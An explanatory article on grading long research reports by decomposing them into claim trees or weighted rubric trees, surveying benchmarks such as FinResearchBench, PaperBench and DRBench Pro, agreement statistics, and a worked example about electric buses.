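# Grading Research Reports by Breaking Them into Claim Trees, and How Reliable This Is

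## What it means to grade a research answer by its claims

A research report is a long answer to a question with no single correct answer, such as whether a city should change its transport policy or how a market will develop over thirty years. Both people and AI systems write such reports. Several companies sell "deep research" products that search the web and return pages of analysis with citations. To grade a report by its claims, a judge splits it into separate statements, works out which statements serve as reasons for which others, checks each one, and combines the verdicts into a grade. The statements form a claim tree, which some papers call a logic tree, with each claim placed above the claims and evidence offered for it. The main alternative is holistic grading, in which a judge reads the whole report and gives one overall verdict. The judge can be a person or a language model in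 both cases.

### Why a report is hard to grade

In *FinResearchBench*, a test for AI systems that write financial research, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that graders of these reports have no reference document to guide them and no ground truth to check the reports against. They add that even experienced experts find it hard to give such a report a single quality score, and they doubt that a language model asked for a score directly would give a reliable one.

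Two good reports on the same question can also have little in common. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 360 reports from nine AI systems, gives the example of a question about Japan's elderly consumers up to 2050. One report estimates total demand under several scenarios and tests how far the forecast depends on its assumptions. Another divides older people into groups and looks at what each might buy. Both address the task, so a grader who treated either one as the model answer would mark the other down unfairly.

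Checking can also be slow, because a report may contain hundreds of claims and a single claim can take hours to verify, according to Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) in *DeepFact*. At one hour each, 200 claims would take an expert five working weeks. Automatic fact-checkers exist, but Huang and colleagues note that most match simple factual statements against short snippets of text, which may not work for claims that rest on whole scientific papers.

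### A report on buses, drawn as a tree

Imagine that a city asks whether it should replace its diesel buses with electric ones and receives a short report. All the facts and figures here are invented. Its tree looks like this:

- Conclusion: the city should replace its diesel buses with electric ones.
  - A. Replacement would improve residents' health.
    - A1. Nitrogen dioxide on the main bus corridor exceeds the legal limit.
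    - A2. Diesel buses emit 30% of the nitrogen dioxide on that corridor.
    - A3. Asthma admissions are higher along the corridor than elsewhere in the city.
  - B. Electric buses would cost the city less over their lifetime.
    - B1. An electric bus costs $300,000 more to buy.
    - B2. It saves $30,000 a year in fuel and maintenance.
    - B3. A bus stays in service for 14 years.
  - C. The city can run electric buses without cutting services.
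    - C1. The longest daily route is 180 km.
    - C2. The buses on offer run 250 km on one charge, even in winter.
    - C3. The depot's grid connection can charge the whole fleet overnight.

Each of these 13 lines is a node, meaning one claim or one piece of evidence. A support link connects a node to the claim it gives a reason for. Every node except the conclusion has one link leading up from it, so there are 12 links. The nine pieces of evidence are leaves because they have nothing below them.

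An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the verdicts on nodes into a grade, and the choice of rule can change the grade considerably. Suppose a judge finds that the true saving in B2 is $15,000 a year. If the judge marks only that node wrong, a rule that counts the share of correct nodes gives 12 out of 13, or 92%. But $15,000 a year over 14 years is $210,000, which doesn't cover the extra purchase price, so B fails too and the conclusion loses one of its three arguments. A stricter rule, under which a claim fails whenever any node beneath it fails, rejects B2, B and the conclusion, which gives 10 out of 13, or 77%.

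There are three things a grader may want to know about this report, and they come apart easily.

A grader can check whether each claim is true, but the source that the report cites is a weak standard for this. Huang and colleagues argue that checking citations skips every claim without one, and that a cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They check claims against the wider scientific literature instead.

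Another is whether the claims support the conclusion. Even if all nine leaves were true, A3 would still be a poor reason for A, since asthma may be more common along the corridor because the housing is worse or because lorries use the same road. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which a report can cite accurate statistics and read well while its central claims lack adequate support, so readers can't see how the conclusion follows.

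The last is whether anything important is missing. By the report's figures, an electric bus saves $420,000 in running costs and costs $300,000 more to buy, for a net gain of $120,000. But if the battery needs replacing after eight years, at $150,000, the gain becomes a loss of $30,000. Every leaf under B would still be true, so a judge checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong unless they already knew that batteries wear out.

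### Lists, trees and graphs

The simplest way to store a report's claims is a flat list, which records the claims but not the links between them. A grader can use the list to check whether each claim is true, but not whether one claim supports another, because the list doesn't show that B depends on B2.

In a tree, every node except the conclusion supports exactly one other node, but a plain tree doesn't show whether premises support a claim independently or only together. Lawrence and Reed (2019), in *Argument Mining*, a survey of automatic methods for finding arguments in text, call the first kind of argument convergent and the second linked. B is linked, because the calculation cannot be done if the purchase price, the yearly saving or the service life is missing. A is closer to convergent, because the pollution figures would still provide some support without A3.

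In a general graph, a node can have more than one parent, so the graph can hold what Lawrence and Reed call a divergent argument, where one premise supports several conclusions. The bus report arguably contains one. If the depot's existing grid connection is good enough (C3), the city also avoids paying for a new one, which is a reason for B. To keep the tree, whoever draws it must either leave out that link or write C3 twice. If C3 appears twice, a mistake about the grid counts against the report at two nodes instead of one.

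Arguments that don't fit a tree are common in at least one kind of ordinary writing. Niculae, Park and Cardie (2017), in *Argument Mining with Structured SVMs and RNNs*, released a collection of 731 web comments on proposed rules for debt collectors, with the arguments marked by hand. Over 20% of the comments contained a structure that no tree allows. In one of them, the remark that most companies have rules about personal calls supports two claims, that colleagues may report a debtor who keeps getting calls and that a collector should hang up on learning that the debtor is at work. Web comments are looser than research reports, and 28% of these had no support links at all, so the 20% figure is more a reason to be cautious about trees than an estimate of how often research reports don't fit them.

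Real arguments also include objections, which a tree made only of support links cannot represent. Lawrence and Reed distinguish evidence against a conclusion from an attack on the step that leads to it, such as the point about housing and asthma above.

### Starting from the answer or from what it should contain

Answer-side decomposition splits the report under review into claims and checks each one. For the bus report, it produces the 13 nodes above. A natural grade is precision, the share of the report's claims that have support.

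Reference-side decomposition starts with what the report should contain. Someone splits that content into items, and the judge looks for each one in the report. For the bus question, the items might be purchase price, running costs, battery replacement, charging, air quality, and alternatives such as hydrogen buses. The report covers four of the six, so its completeness, the share of expected items it covers, is 67%. This method catches the omission of battery replacement. It may well miss the false figure in B2, because the report discusses running costs and the judge marks that item as covered.

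Such a list of requirements is a rubric, a term from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria. They distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions of quality separately, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. A rubric arranged as a hierarchy before grading begins is a rubric tree. Rubrics can get long. Wu and colleagues fixed 1,099 criteria for 40 research questions, and 669 of them concern whether a report does what the question asked and covers the required material.

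Grading against a reference requires somebody to decide in advance what a good answer contains, which is its weak point. For the question about Japan's elderly consumers, a list based on demand forecasts would penalise the report about consumer groups. Wu and colleagues asked their reviewers to keep the criteria flexible enough to allow different valid approaches, and they used direct comparisons between pairs of reports for most judgments of reasoning.

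### Where the method comes from

The idea that an argument has parts with different functions owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) describes his best-known example, in which someone claims that Harry is a British subject. The datum (later writers often say "grounds") is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant, a general rule that connects the datum to the claim, is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be British. Toulmin also included a qualifier ("presumably"), the backing for the warrant (the nationality statutes), and rebuttals, which are exceptions such as both of Harry's parents being aliens.

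Most claim trees represent claims and grounds as nodes but leave the warrant implicit in the support link. This is a problem because a bad inference often rests on a bad warrant. For example, the step from A3 to A depends on an unwritten rule that more asthma near a bus route generally means harm from buses. Zhao and colleagues brought back Toulmin's scheme for this reason. Their judges assess whether a report provides sufficient evidence, makes its warrants explicit, and qualifies its conclusions.

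Analysts drew argument diagrams by hand long before computers could. The analyst cuts the text into segments, discards those that are not part of an argument, links the rest, and, if needed, labels the type of reasoning. This is slow work. Lawrence and Reed cite an estimate of over 7,000 hours for one team's maps of the debate on whether computers can think. Argument mining is the attempt to automate this work, and the field has had its own annual workshop since 2014. Unstated premises make the manual analysis difficult from the first step, because writers leave out what they think is obvious and sometimes what they would rather hide. Current systems that use a language model to extract a tree from a whole report have the same problem.

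Checking long texts claim by claim became widespread after Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed a measure of the same name. They had language models write short biographies of 183 people. Human annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and a different group of annotators compared every fact with English Wikipedia. The score of a text is

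number of atomic facts that the source supports ÷ number of atomic facts in the text,

and a model's score is the average over the prompts it did not decline to answer. ChatGPT, as it then was, scored 58%. Min and colleagues chose facts over sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The labour was considerable even so: a biography of 110 to 155 words broke into 26 to 41 facts on average and cost $4 to check. They therefore also built an automatic version, whose best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores.

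The formula makes three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come close to meeting these assumptions, but the bus report doesn't, because its conclusion is debatable, B2 matters far more than C1, and published studies of bus costs could easily disagree. Min and colleagues say the measure does not apply to open-ended and debatable material. It also does not penalize omissions. One biography of Mary I of England in their paper has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the two steps and all three assumptions.

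A score of this kind depends on how the text is split into claims as well as on the text itself. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split the same biographies by several methods and got different FActScores. The most thorough method produced an average of 42 claims per biography that were faithful to the original sentences, and the coarsest produced 20.

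### How to read the agreement statistics

Studies of these methods usually compare a judge with human experts, and five statistics come up again and again.

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. If an expert accepts 90 of 100 claims and a language model accepts all 100, they agree on 90% of the claims, even though the model accepted all 10 that the expert rejected.

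Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their own proportions of verdicts but assigned them at random. In the example, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0, while perfect agreement would give 1. The automatic judge of Wu and colleagues matched 69 of 80 human preferences, for an agreement of 86% and a kappa of 0.75.

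Correcting for chance can lower an agreement figure considerably. In *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (2020), annotators agreed on 94% of the possible support links in students' peer reviews. Since 92% of the pairs had no link, chance alone would have produced about 88% agreement, and the corrected figure (Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa) was 0.49. In Stab and Gurevych's *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016), annotators who looked for the major claims of essays had similar raw agreement, 98%, but a kappa of 0.88. Even corrected figures need careful reading, because kappa depends on how common each verdict is, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing its values across studies.

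Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict, so rare and common verdicts count equally. The F1 for a verdict is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that are right, and recall, the share of true cases that the judge finds. The model that accepts all 100 claims has an F1 of 0.95 on "accept" and 0 on "reject", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

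Kendall and Spearman correlations compare rankings, and both run from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Kendall's is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that flip. If experts rank four reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and a grader swaps the last two, five of the six pairs keep their order and one flips, which gives (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Spearman's is based on how far each report moves in the ranking, and gives 0.8 for the same swap. It gives long moves more weight. If the grader instead puts the experts' favourite last and keeps the others in order, Kendall's is 0 and Spearman's is −0.2. Neither measures how high the grades are, so a grader who gives every report 20 points too many can still score 1.

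## Extracting a claim tree from a finished report and scoring it

Answer-side decomposition requires a claim tree, but most reports are written as continuous prose, so the tree must first be extracted. A full pipeline has eight steps: split the report into segments, extract the claims, restore the context each claim loses in isolation, label each node's type, draw the support links, check the leaves against sources, check whether each claim is supported by the nodes below it, and combine the verdicts into a grade. Language models now do most of this work. None of the systems described here performs all eight steps, and they differ most in how they use the finished tree.

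Sun and colleagues use one of the simplest designs, in which a language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their experiments) makes two passes. The first pass turns the whole report into a tree and labels every node as an argument or as evidence. Arguments are claims, hypotheses and insights that come from reasoning, while evidence means concrete statements such as data points. The model must keep to the report's content and add no interpretation. In the second pass, a model judges whether the nodes below each argument can support it.

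The design assumes that an analyst splits a broad topic into sub-topics until each is specific enough to research, then writes up from the evidence to the conclusion. The extraction runs this process in reverse. This assumption is plausible for a broker's analysis of one stock. It is less clear what the right tree would be for a report that surveys a subject without arguing for much, and a model told to return a tree will probably return one anyway.

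### From prose to nodes

Splitting a report into segments is mostly mechanical. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert-level report tasks, numbers the paragraphs and sentences so that each claim can be traced to its place in the text. A model that reads a long report all at once tends to overlook material in the middle, so *DEER* extracts claims from 20 sentences at a time and supplies the full report as background. With this setting, GPT-5-mini found 91% of the claims that human evaluators had extracted. Batches of 10 sentences raised that to 92% but cost $0.16 instead of $0.10. The human extraction covered only two reports, which contained 728 claims in total.

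Deciding what counts as one claim is harder. Han and colleagues split any sentence that makes several. Wu and colleagues tell their model to separate claims that a reader could assess independently, but not to create a node for every number. They also have it merge repeated statements of the same claim. Merging affects the grade because reports repeat claims. If claim B, that electric buses would cost less, appears in both the summary and the conclusion of the bus report, a careless extraction will store it twice and may even treat one copy as a reason for the other.

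Many claims are also unclear outside their paragraph. B2 in the bus tree reads "It saves $30,000 a year in fuel and maintenance", and a checker who sees only that sentence can't tell what "it" is. Han and colleagues replace pronouns with the things they refer to, which would give "An electric bus saves the city $30,000 a year in fuel and maintenance". Conditions are easier to miss than pronouns. Suppose the saving holds only at current diesel prices, and the report mentions this once, in a note above a table. Without the note, the checker will test a stronger claim than the report made. Wu and colleagues therefore store each claim with its conditions and pointers to the passages that state them.

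A node's type determines how to check it. Wu and colleagues use five types: reported inputs, assumptions, inferences, recommendations and qualifications. The 14-year service life in B3 is a reported input if the report takes it from fleet records, and a checker can look it up. If the author supposed it, it is an assumption, and the checker can assess whether it is reasonable. Under Sun and colleagues' two-way split, both would probably count as evidence.

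Each of these steps can introduce extraction errors. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a tool for analysing arguments across documents, adds a pass that compares each piece of extracted evidence with the surrounding text and stores its source passage. This can catch invented evidence but not missed claims. Sun and colleagues tested their extraction on reports with known trees and found it least accurate for small trees.

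### Drawing the support links

A link in a plain tree records only that one node sits below another. In the graphs of Wu and colleagues, each relation joins one or more premises to a conclusion and has one of four types:

- Support means that the premises give a reason for the conclusion.
- Qualification narrows the scope of a claim.
- Rebuttal challenges or weakens a claim.
- Synthesis covers factors that the author weighs together in a recommendation or summary, without any logical proof.

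The model also marks each premise of a support relation as necessary or contributory, and flags links it reconstructed because the author left them implicit.

This vocabulary fits the bus report better than a plain tree does. All three leaves under B are necessary, while the asthma figures are only contributory for A. The step from A, B and C to the recommendation is a synthesis, and C3 can support both B and C without appearing twice. An error in B2 would remove the support for B and weaken the recommendation without automatically overturning it. That seems closer to how a careful reader would respond than either of the rules that gave 92% and 77% earlier.

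Vink and colleagues also turn Toulmin's other elements into nodes, and a rebuttal can target the claim, the evidence or the warrant. In their example, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug that worked in mice will help patients. None of the researcher's six papers states the rule that connects the mouse results to human benefit, so the software adds it as a warrant and marks it as inferred. The researcher can then question that step while accepting every mouse result. A judge could likewise accept the asthma admissions data but reject the unstated rule used to conclude that buses are the cause.

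A model has to write the missing warrant, and it may choose a worse one than the author had in mind. A grader who penalises that warrant is then penalising the model's guess. Vink and colleagues run a second pass that confirms, modifies or rejects each warrant, but a model does this checking too. Their system helps people analyse arguments and gives no grades, so a user can correct a bad guess, but nobody would be there to correct it in automatic grading.

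### Checking the leaves against sources

Han and colleagues try to check claims without a citation as well as those with one. They first sort claims into six types: claims with their own citation, claims that rely on a source cited earlier in the same section, claims that rely on a source cited in a previous section, recaps, claims that need no citation, and claims with no identifiable source. The system then checks the types for which it can find a source, either in the sentence itself or earlier in the report.

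To find the source of an uncited claim, a model identifies the earlier sentences that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits their citations. In symbols, the set of sources to check for sentence *i* is

V(*i*) = C(*i*) ∪ all C(*k*) for *k* in R(*i*),

where C(*i*) is the set of citations in the sentence itself and R(*i*) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on. Suppose the bus report cites an emissions inventory for the statement that diesel buses emit 30% of the nitrogen dioxide on the corridor. Two paragraphs later it says, without a citation, that replacing them would remove almost a third of this pollution. The later sentence inherits the inventory as its source.

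Han and colleagues tested this tracing on 131 uncited claims. They compared the citations found with the correct ones using the Jaccard index (the number of citations in both sets divided by the number in either) and got 0.71. Collecting every citation from the surrounding sentences recovered up to 93% of the correct ones, but also many irrelevant ones. The test included only claims whose type the model had already classified correctly. Classification had an F1 of only about 0.68, so tracing would probably do worse in normal use.

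A source supports a claim only if it clearly and directly contains the claim's core facts. This test works well for the emissions figure but badly for claim B. The report itself calculates that electric buses would save this particular city money, so no outside source contains that conclusion. A strict checker may reject such a claim even when the calculation is correct, while a lenient one may accept a bad inference because each fact it uses has a source.

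Han and colleagues report factuality and coverage separately. Factuality is the share of checkable claims that their sources support, and coverage is the share of all claims that are checkable. The separation is useful because a claim with no identifiable source lowers coverage but doesn't affect factuality. A report could therefore get full marks for factuality even if half its claims have no identifiable source.

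Wu and colleagues check far fewer claims. Their judge mostly asks for a check when the answer could change a score. The model then reads the cited page before searching more widely, and records separately whether the page supports the claim and whether the claim is true. In one case, a report on removing alcohol from wine described a machine called a spinning cone column and cited a study for its operating temperatures. The study was about GoLo, a different process that has no moving parts and runs under other conditions. A checker that only confirmed that the source existed and was about dealcoholised wine would have accepted the citation. The finding lowered the report's evidence score from 4 to 3 out of 5. In a wider audit, however, Wu and colleagues found errors where the system had confused publication years or lowered a score because it couldn't open a source.

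### Checking whether the children support the parent

In their second pass, Sun and colleagues ask a model this question directly, one argument node at a time. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, break it into smaller questions and use an algorithm to reach the final verdict.

Their method treats a text as a series of segments, the first of which is the question or case description. It pairs each later segment with sets of one or two earlier segments, and a language model labels each pairing. "Entailment" means that the earlier text establishes the later segment, and "implied" means that it gives weaker support. The other labels are "neutral" and "contradiction". The model must judge each pairing without using the rest of the text.

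The algorithm discards neutral links and counts contradictions against a segment. It also drops an implied link if the nearest premise is three or more segments back, because distant weak links often reflect a shared topic and no real support. Then it works backwards from each segment. At least one set of premises must support the segment, and every premise in that set must itself trace back to the opening context. Segments get one of three labels:

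- Supported: the search finds a complete chain back to the context.
- Unsupported: some links exist, but every chain breaks before it reaches the context.
- Orphan: no earlier segment gives usable support.

In one of their examples, a language model recommended reassurance for a patient with a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum). The search found support for the claim that the varicocele was relevant, but the recommendation also relied on the claim that an emergency was unlikely. That second claim was an orphan, so the recommendation was labeled unsupported. Physicians agreed that the recommendation was wrong, but they accepted the claim about emergencies. The labels describe how a text supports itself, so a true statement can be an orphan, and steps that follow from a false early premise can still count as supported.

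Kohli and colleagues compared the search with direct judgments on 305 segments from 40 such cases. When the model GPT-OSS-120B judged each segment directly, it accepted 95% of the good segments but caught only 21% of the problematic ones. When the same model only labelled links, the search accepted 53% of the good segments and caught 64% of the problematic ones. A reviewer using the search would miss fewer problematic segments but would have to recheck nearly half of the good ones.

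These were short texts, averaging fewer than eight segments each, and the method would need changes before it could handle a research report. It requires premises to come before the claims they support, but the bus report opens with its conclusion. It also limits premise sets to two segments. Claim B needs three, so the report would have to state an intermediate result, such as a lifetime saving of $420,000. Every chain must also end in the opening context. A clinical case includes the patient's history there, but the question about buses supplies no facts, so the report's evidence would consist of orphans unless someone added the sources to the context. The number of pairings also grows quickly with length, and a model that labels every one would have to label about 1.3 million for a report of 200 segments.

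Zhao and colleagues judge support without extracting a tree. They ask whether a reader can trace, understand and verify the reasoning, and divide this into three layers with eight dimensions:

- Macro-logic concerns the whole report: whether it takes a clear position on the question, whether each section contributes to that position, and whether definitions and figures stay consistent.
- Expositional logic concerns the flow: whether the report introduces concepts before it uses them, and whether each passage advances the argument from the one before.
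- Structural logic is the layer based on Toulmin's scheme. Besides evidence, warrants and qualifiers, it covers causal reasoning and counterpoints.

For each pair of reports and each dimension, a model writes a question, points to the passages worth inspecting, and gives an example of a good and a bad treatment. Three trained annotators then choose the better report. In the bus example, the question under warrants might be which report better explains why buses, rather than poor housing, are responsible for the asthma admissions.

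This avoids errors from a badly extracted tree, and it can catch the flaw in the asthma argument, which no source check would find. But the verdicts apply to dimensions, so they don't show how a fault in one claim affects the claims above it. And because the model writes the questions after seeing both reports, the questions used to judge a report may change from one comparison to the next. Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge for this task, partly because they found that ordinary language-model judges respond to superficial features such as length.

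### Scoring the shape of the tree

Sun and colleagues give each report ten scores out of 100 and average them with equal weights. A model awards six of the ten, among them logical consistency and clarity of viewpoint. One depends on the number of words per subheading. The other three depend on the shape of the extracted tree:

- Width = 33.33 × (average number of children − 1).
- Depth = 0.4*M* + 0.6*L*, where *M* = 25 × (maximum depth − 2) and *L* = 40 × (average depth of the leaves − 1.5).
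- Information density = 0.7*N* + 0.3*E*, where *N* = 2 × (number of nodes − 5) and *E* is the percentage of nodes that are evidence.

Width, *M*, *L* and *N* are each limited to between 0 and 100. The three formulas don't use the verdicts from the second pass, so a claim adds the same amount to these scores whether or not its evidence supports it.

Sun and colleagues describe the average number of children as an average over all nodes in the tree. A tree has one fewer link than it has nodes, so this average is always below 1 and would make every width score 0. Their published width scores are around 50, so the average presumably covers only nodes that have children. The formulas also don't specify whether the root's depth is 0 or 1, and the calculations here use 1.

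In the bus tree, the conclusion and claims A, B and C each have three children, so width is 33.33 × 2 = 66.7. Every leaf is at depth 3, so *M* = 25, *L* = 60 and the depth score is 46. (If the root were at depth 0, the depth score would be 12.) The tree has 13 nodes, so *N* = 16. Nine of them are evidence, so *E* = 69.2. Information density is therefore 11.2 + 20.8 = 32.0.

If the true saving in B2 is $15,000 a year, the financial case for the buses fails, but all three scores stay the same. Padding the report changes the scores a great deal. The author could add 20 trivial pieces of evidence below A, B and C, such as the colour of the buses and the number of seats, or insert a restatement between each of these claims and its evidence, such as "Cleaner buses would mean healthier residents" below A.

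| Version of the bus report | Width | Depth | Information density |
|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 66.7 | 46 | 32.0 |
| With 20 trivial pieces of evidence | 100 | 46 | 65.6 |
| With three restatements | 38.1 | 80 | 32.3 |
| With both | 100 | 80 | 67.6 |

The trivial evidence alone adds 6.7 points to the overall grade if the other seven scores stay the same, and the two kinds of padding together add 10.3. For comparison, the best and third-best AI systems in the benchmark are 5.9 points apart.

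Counting nodes penalizes a report that asserts a conclusion with no evidence, because its tree is tiny. But adding nodes raises the score until the tree has 55, whatever those nodes contain. Han and colleagues also reward volume, but they count only supported claims, and a report needs 136 of them for full marks on their measure of information. This only partly solves the problem, because irrelevant facts would still raise the score if they were true and had sources.

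Sun and colleagues ranked Google's Gemini first with 76.60, OpenAI's system second with 74.15 and Cashcat Pro third with 70.73. Cashcat Pro belongs to FinStep, which employs some of the researchers, and the researchers chose the seven question types from those that users of their own online product asked most often. The ranking is therefore not an independent test, though this doesn't show that it is biased.

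They also collected 20 expert-written reports from reputable institutions and had the three leading systems write reports on the same topics. The table gives the shape scores, the score for how well charts and text work together, and the overall grade. Gemini's overall grade is the mean of its ten scores.

| Author | Width | Depth | Information density | Charts and text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
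| Experts | 55.77 | 83.31 | 46.15 | 100.00 | 81.43 |
| Gemini | 51.00 | 81.46 | 47.66 | 46.87 | 77.05 |
| OpenAI | 50.29 | 79.36 | 49.82 | 22.13 | 72.03 |
| Cashcat Pro | 51.28 | 77.56 | 46.68 | 75.00 | 71.86 |

The experts came first overall but last on information density. The margins are small, and an expert who leaves out weak evidence would lose points, so information density probably doesn't track quality among reports that are already competent. The tree did little to separate the experts from the AI systems, since its three shape scores together account for only half a point to one point of the experts' lead, which ranges from 4.4 to 9.6 points. Their lead over Gemini comes from the chart score, without which the experts would average 79.4 and Gemini 80.4.

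### Using the graph to guide a judge

Wu and colleagues extract a richer graph than Sun and colleagues do, but they do not score it. They use it to help a judge find the passages that matter when two reports take different approaches to the same question.

A judge first audits each report by reading the original text without the graph and rating it from 1 to 5 on each of a fixed set of criteria. When the judge compares two reports, a model uses their graphs to pick out the claims relevant to each comparison guideline, and the software retrieves the full passages behind those claims. A model then lists up to three substantive differences between the reports. The judge reads these differences along with the original passages and any source checks, and makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the reports.

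The judge is instructed to treat the links in the graph as unverified and not to assume that a point missing from the graph is also missing from the report. A faulty input can weaken the conclusions that depend on it, but the judge can still give credit for a good method. An extraction error therefore does less damage than it would in a formula that counts nodes, although the judge may still overlook a passage that was left out of the graph.

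Wu and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and use a statistical model of the comparisons to estimate how well each report would do against the others on the same question. They average the rating and the estimate where both exist. Responsiveness and evidence each count for 30% of the grade, and insight and readability for 20% each. Since part of the grade comes from comparisons, it depends on which other reports are in the pool.

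ChatGPT Deep Research came first among nine systems with 83.08, just ahead of LongCat-DeepResearch with 82.62. LongCat belongs to Meituan, where most of the benchmark's authors work, so this ranking has the same weakness as the financial one.

The protocol also takes a lot of computation. The recorded evaluation requests for the 360 reports used 688 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 1.9 million per report. It is unclear how much the graphs contribute. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with summaries linked to the same reports, agreement with human preferences fell only from 69 to 67 of 80 pairs, even though that version also withheld the source checks from the final comparisons of content.

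## Scoring a report against a tree built in advance

In reference-side decomposition, the judge checks a report against a rubric tree built beforehand. The judge doesn't extract a tree from the report, so there are no extraction errors, and the requirements are the same for every report on the question.

The links in a rubric tree can also differ from the support links in a claim tree. In the simplest rubric trees, a link means that one requirement is part of a larger one. A report that meets all the smaller requirements also meets the larger one, so the judge only needs to grade the leaves.

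### Weighted requirements

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built trees of this kind at OpenAI to test whether AI systems could replicate machine-learning research. A system received one of 20 papers from a 2024 conference and had to write code from scratch that reproduced the paper's results. The judge graded a folder of code and output, but the same scoring works for a written report.

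The root of each tree requires the system to reproduce the paper's core contributions. The next level has a node for each contribution, and nodes are split further until an expert who knows the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 in the smallest to 1,963 in the largest. Each leaf tests one of three things: whether the code for a step looks correct, whether a particular experiment ran, or whether its result matches the paper. The first two types give partial credit to a system that never reaches the final result.

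Each leaf gets 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score is the grade. Each node's weight reflects its importance relative only to its siblings.

The bus question shows how this works. Here are the six items from the earlier rubric, with invented weights:

- Costs (weight 3)
  - Purchase price (weight 1)
  - Running costs (weight 1)
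  - Battery replacement (weight 2)
- Air quality (weight 2)
- Practicality (weight 1)
  - Charging (weight 3)
  - Alternatives such as hydrogen buses (weight 1)

A leaf's influence on the grade is its share of the weight among its siblings, multiplied by the corresponding share for each node above it. Battery replacement has 2 of the 4 points under costs, and costs has 3 of the 6 points at the top, so battery replacement's influence is 2/4 × 3/6 = 25%. For hydrogen buses it is 1/4 × 1/6 = 4.2%. Air quality has 33.3%, and the other three leaves have 12.5% each. The bus report leaves out batteries and hydrogen, so it scores 70.8%, compared with 67% when all six items counted equally.

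Weights also stop a detailed topic from dominating the grade. If the author splits air quality into ten smaller leaves, the topic still counts for a third of the grade. In an unweighted list, its share would rise from one of six items to ten of 15. In the largest *PaperBench* tree, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves concern whether experiments ran, so an unweighted count would give them 92% of the grade.

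Adding an item can unintentionally reduce the influence of others in the same group. If the author later adds resale value under costs with a weight of 2, the influence of battery replacement falls from 25% to 16.7%, although nobody has decided that batteries matter less.

Grading one submission by hand took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model as the judge. For each leaf, the judge reads the paper, the requirement and the most relevant files from the submission. To test this method, they graded partial replications of five papers by hand and treated their own grades as correct. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.83 on individual leaves, averaged over the papers, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini. An F1 of 0.83 is respectable for such technical work, but it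 still means many wrong verdicts in a tree with hundreds of leaves. Comparing the judge with one set of human grades also can't show where those grades were wrong.

The AI systems' scores date from April 2025 and are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the main test with 21.0%, and o1 scored 13.2%. When the researchers prevented the systems from stopping early and told them to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people who had or were working toward machine-learning doctorates scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1.

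### Breadth and depth in a tree from Wikipedia

Each *PaperBench* tree took several weeks to write. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) automated the work by taking the structure from Wikipedia. They chose two articles in each of 24 domains, such as those on Grameen Bank and the Cray-1 supercomputer, and followed links outward for three steps. Claude Opus 4.8 selected 50 links from the starting article and at most five from every other page. This produced 48 trees with about 1,500 links each.

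Claude then picked three separate groups of ten branches from each tree. A branch is one page linked from the starting article, together with everything below it, and the benchmark treats it as one research direction. Each group became a test case, for 144 cases. For each case, Claude wrote a research question and one criterion for every link. It was instructed not to list the hidden tree's pages in the question. For each criterion, the judge decides whether the report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. There are 44,102 criteria, or about 306 per case.

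The system that writes the report sees only the question. The researchers checked 24 questions against 7,385 hidden page titles and found eight titles that a question revealed.

A Wikipedia link shows that two subjects are related, but not that one is a reason for the other, or even that an answer needs to include the linked subject. Four-fifths of the criteria concern links in the third step from the starting article, and a careful author might reasonably leave those subjects out. The benchmark therefore measures how much related knowledge a report contains, and a report with a poor argument could still score well.

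The scoring works from the leaves up. Let *x*(*v*) be 1 if the report covers the link leading to node *v*, and 0 otherwise. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can also return "partially satisfied", which counts as 0. For a leaf, breadth *B* and depth *D* both equal *x*. For any other node below the root, breadth is

*B*(*v*) = *βx*(*v*) + (1 − *β*) × (average *B* of the children of *v*), with *β* = 0.60.

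The breadth of the whole report is the plain average over the ten directions.

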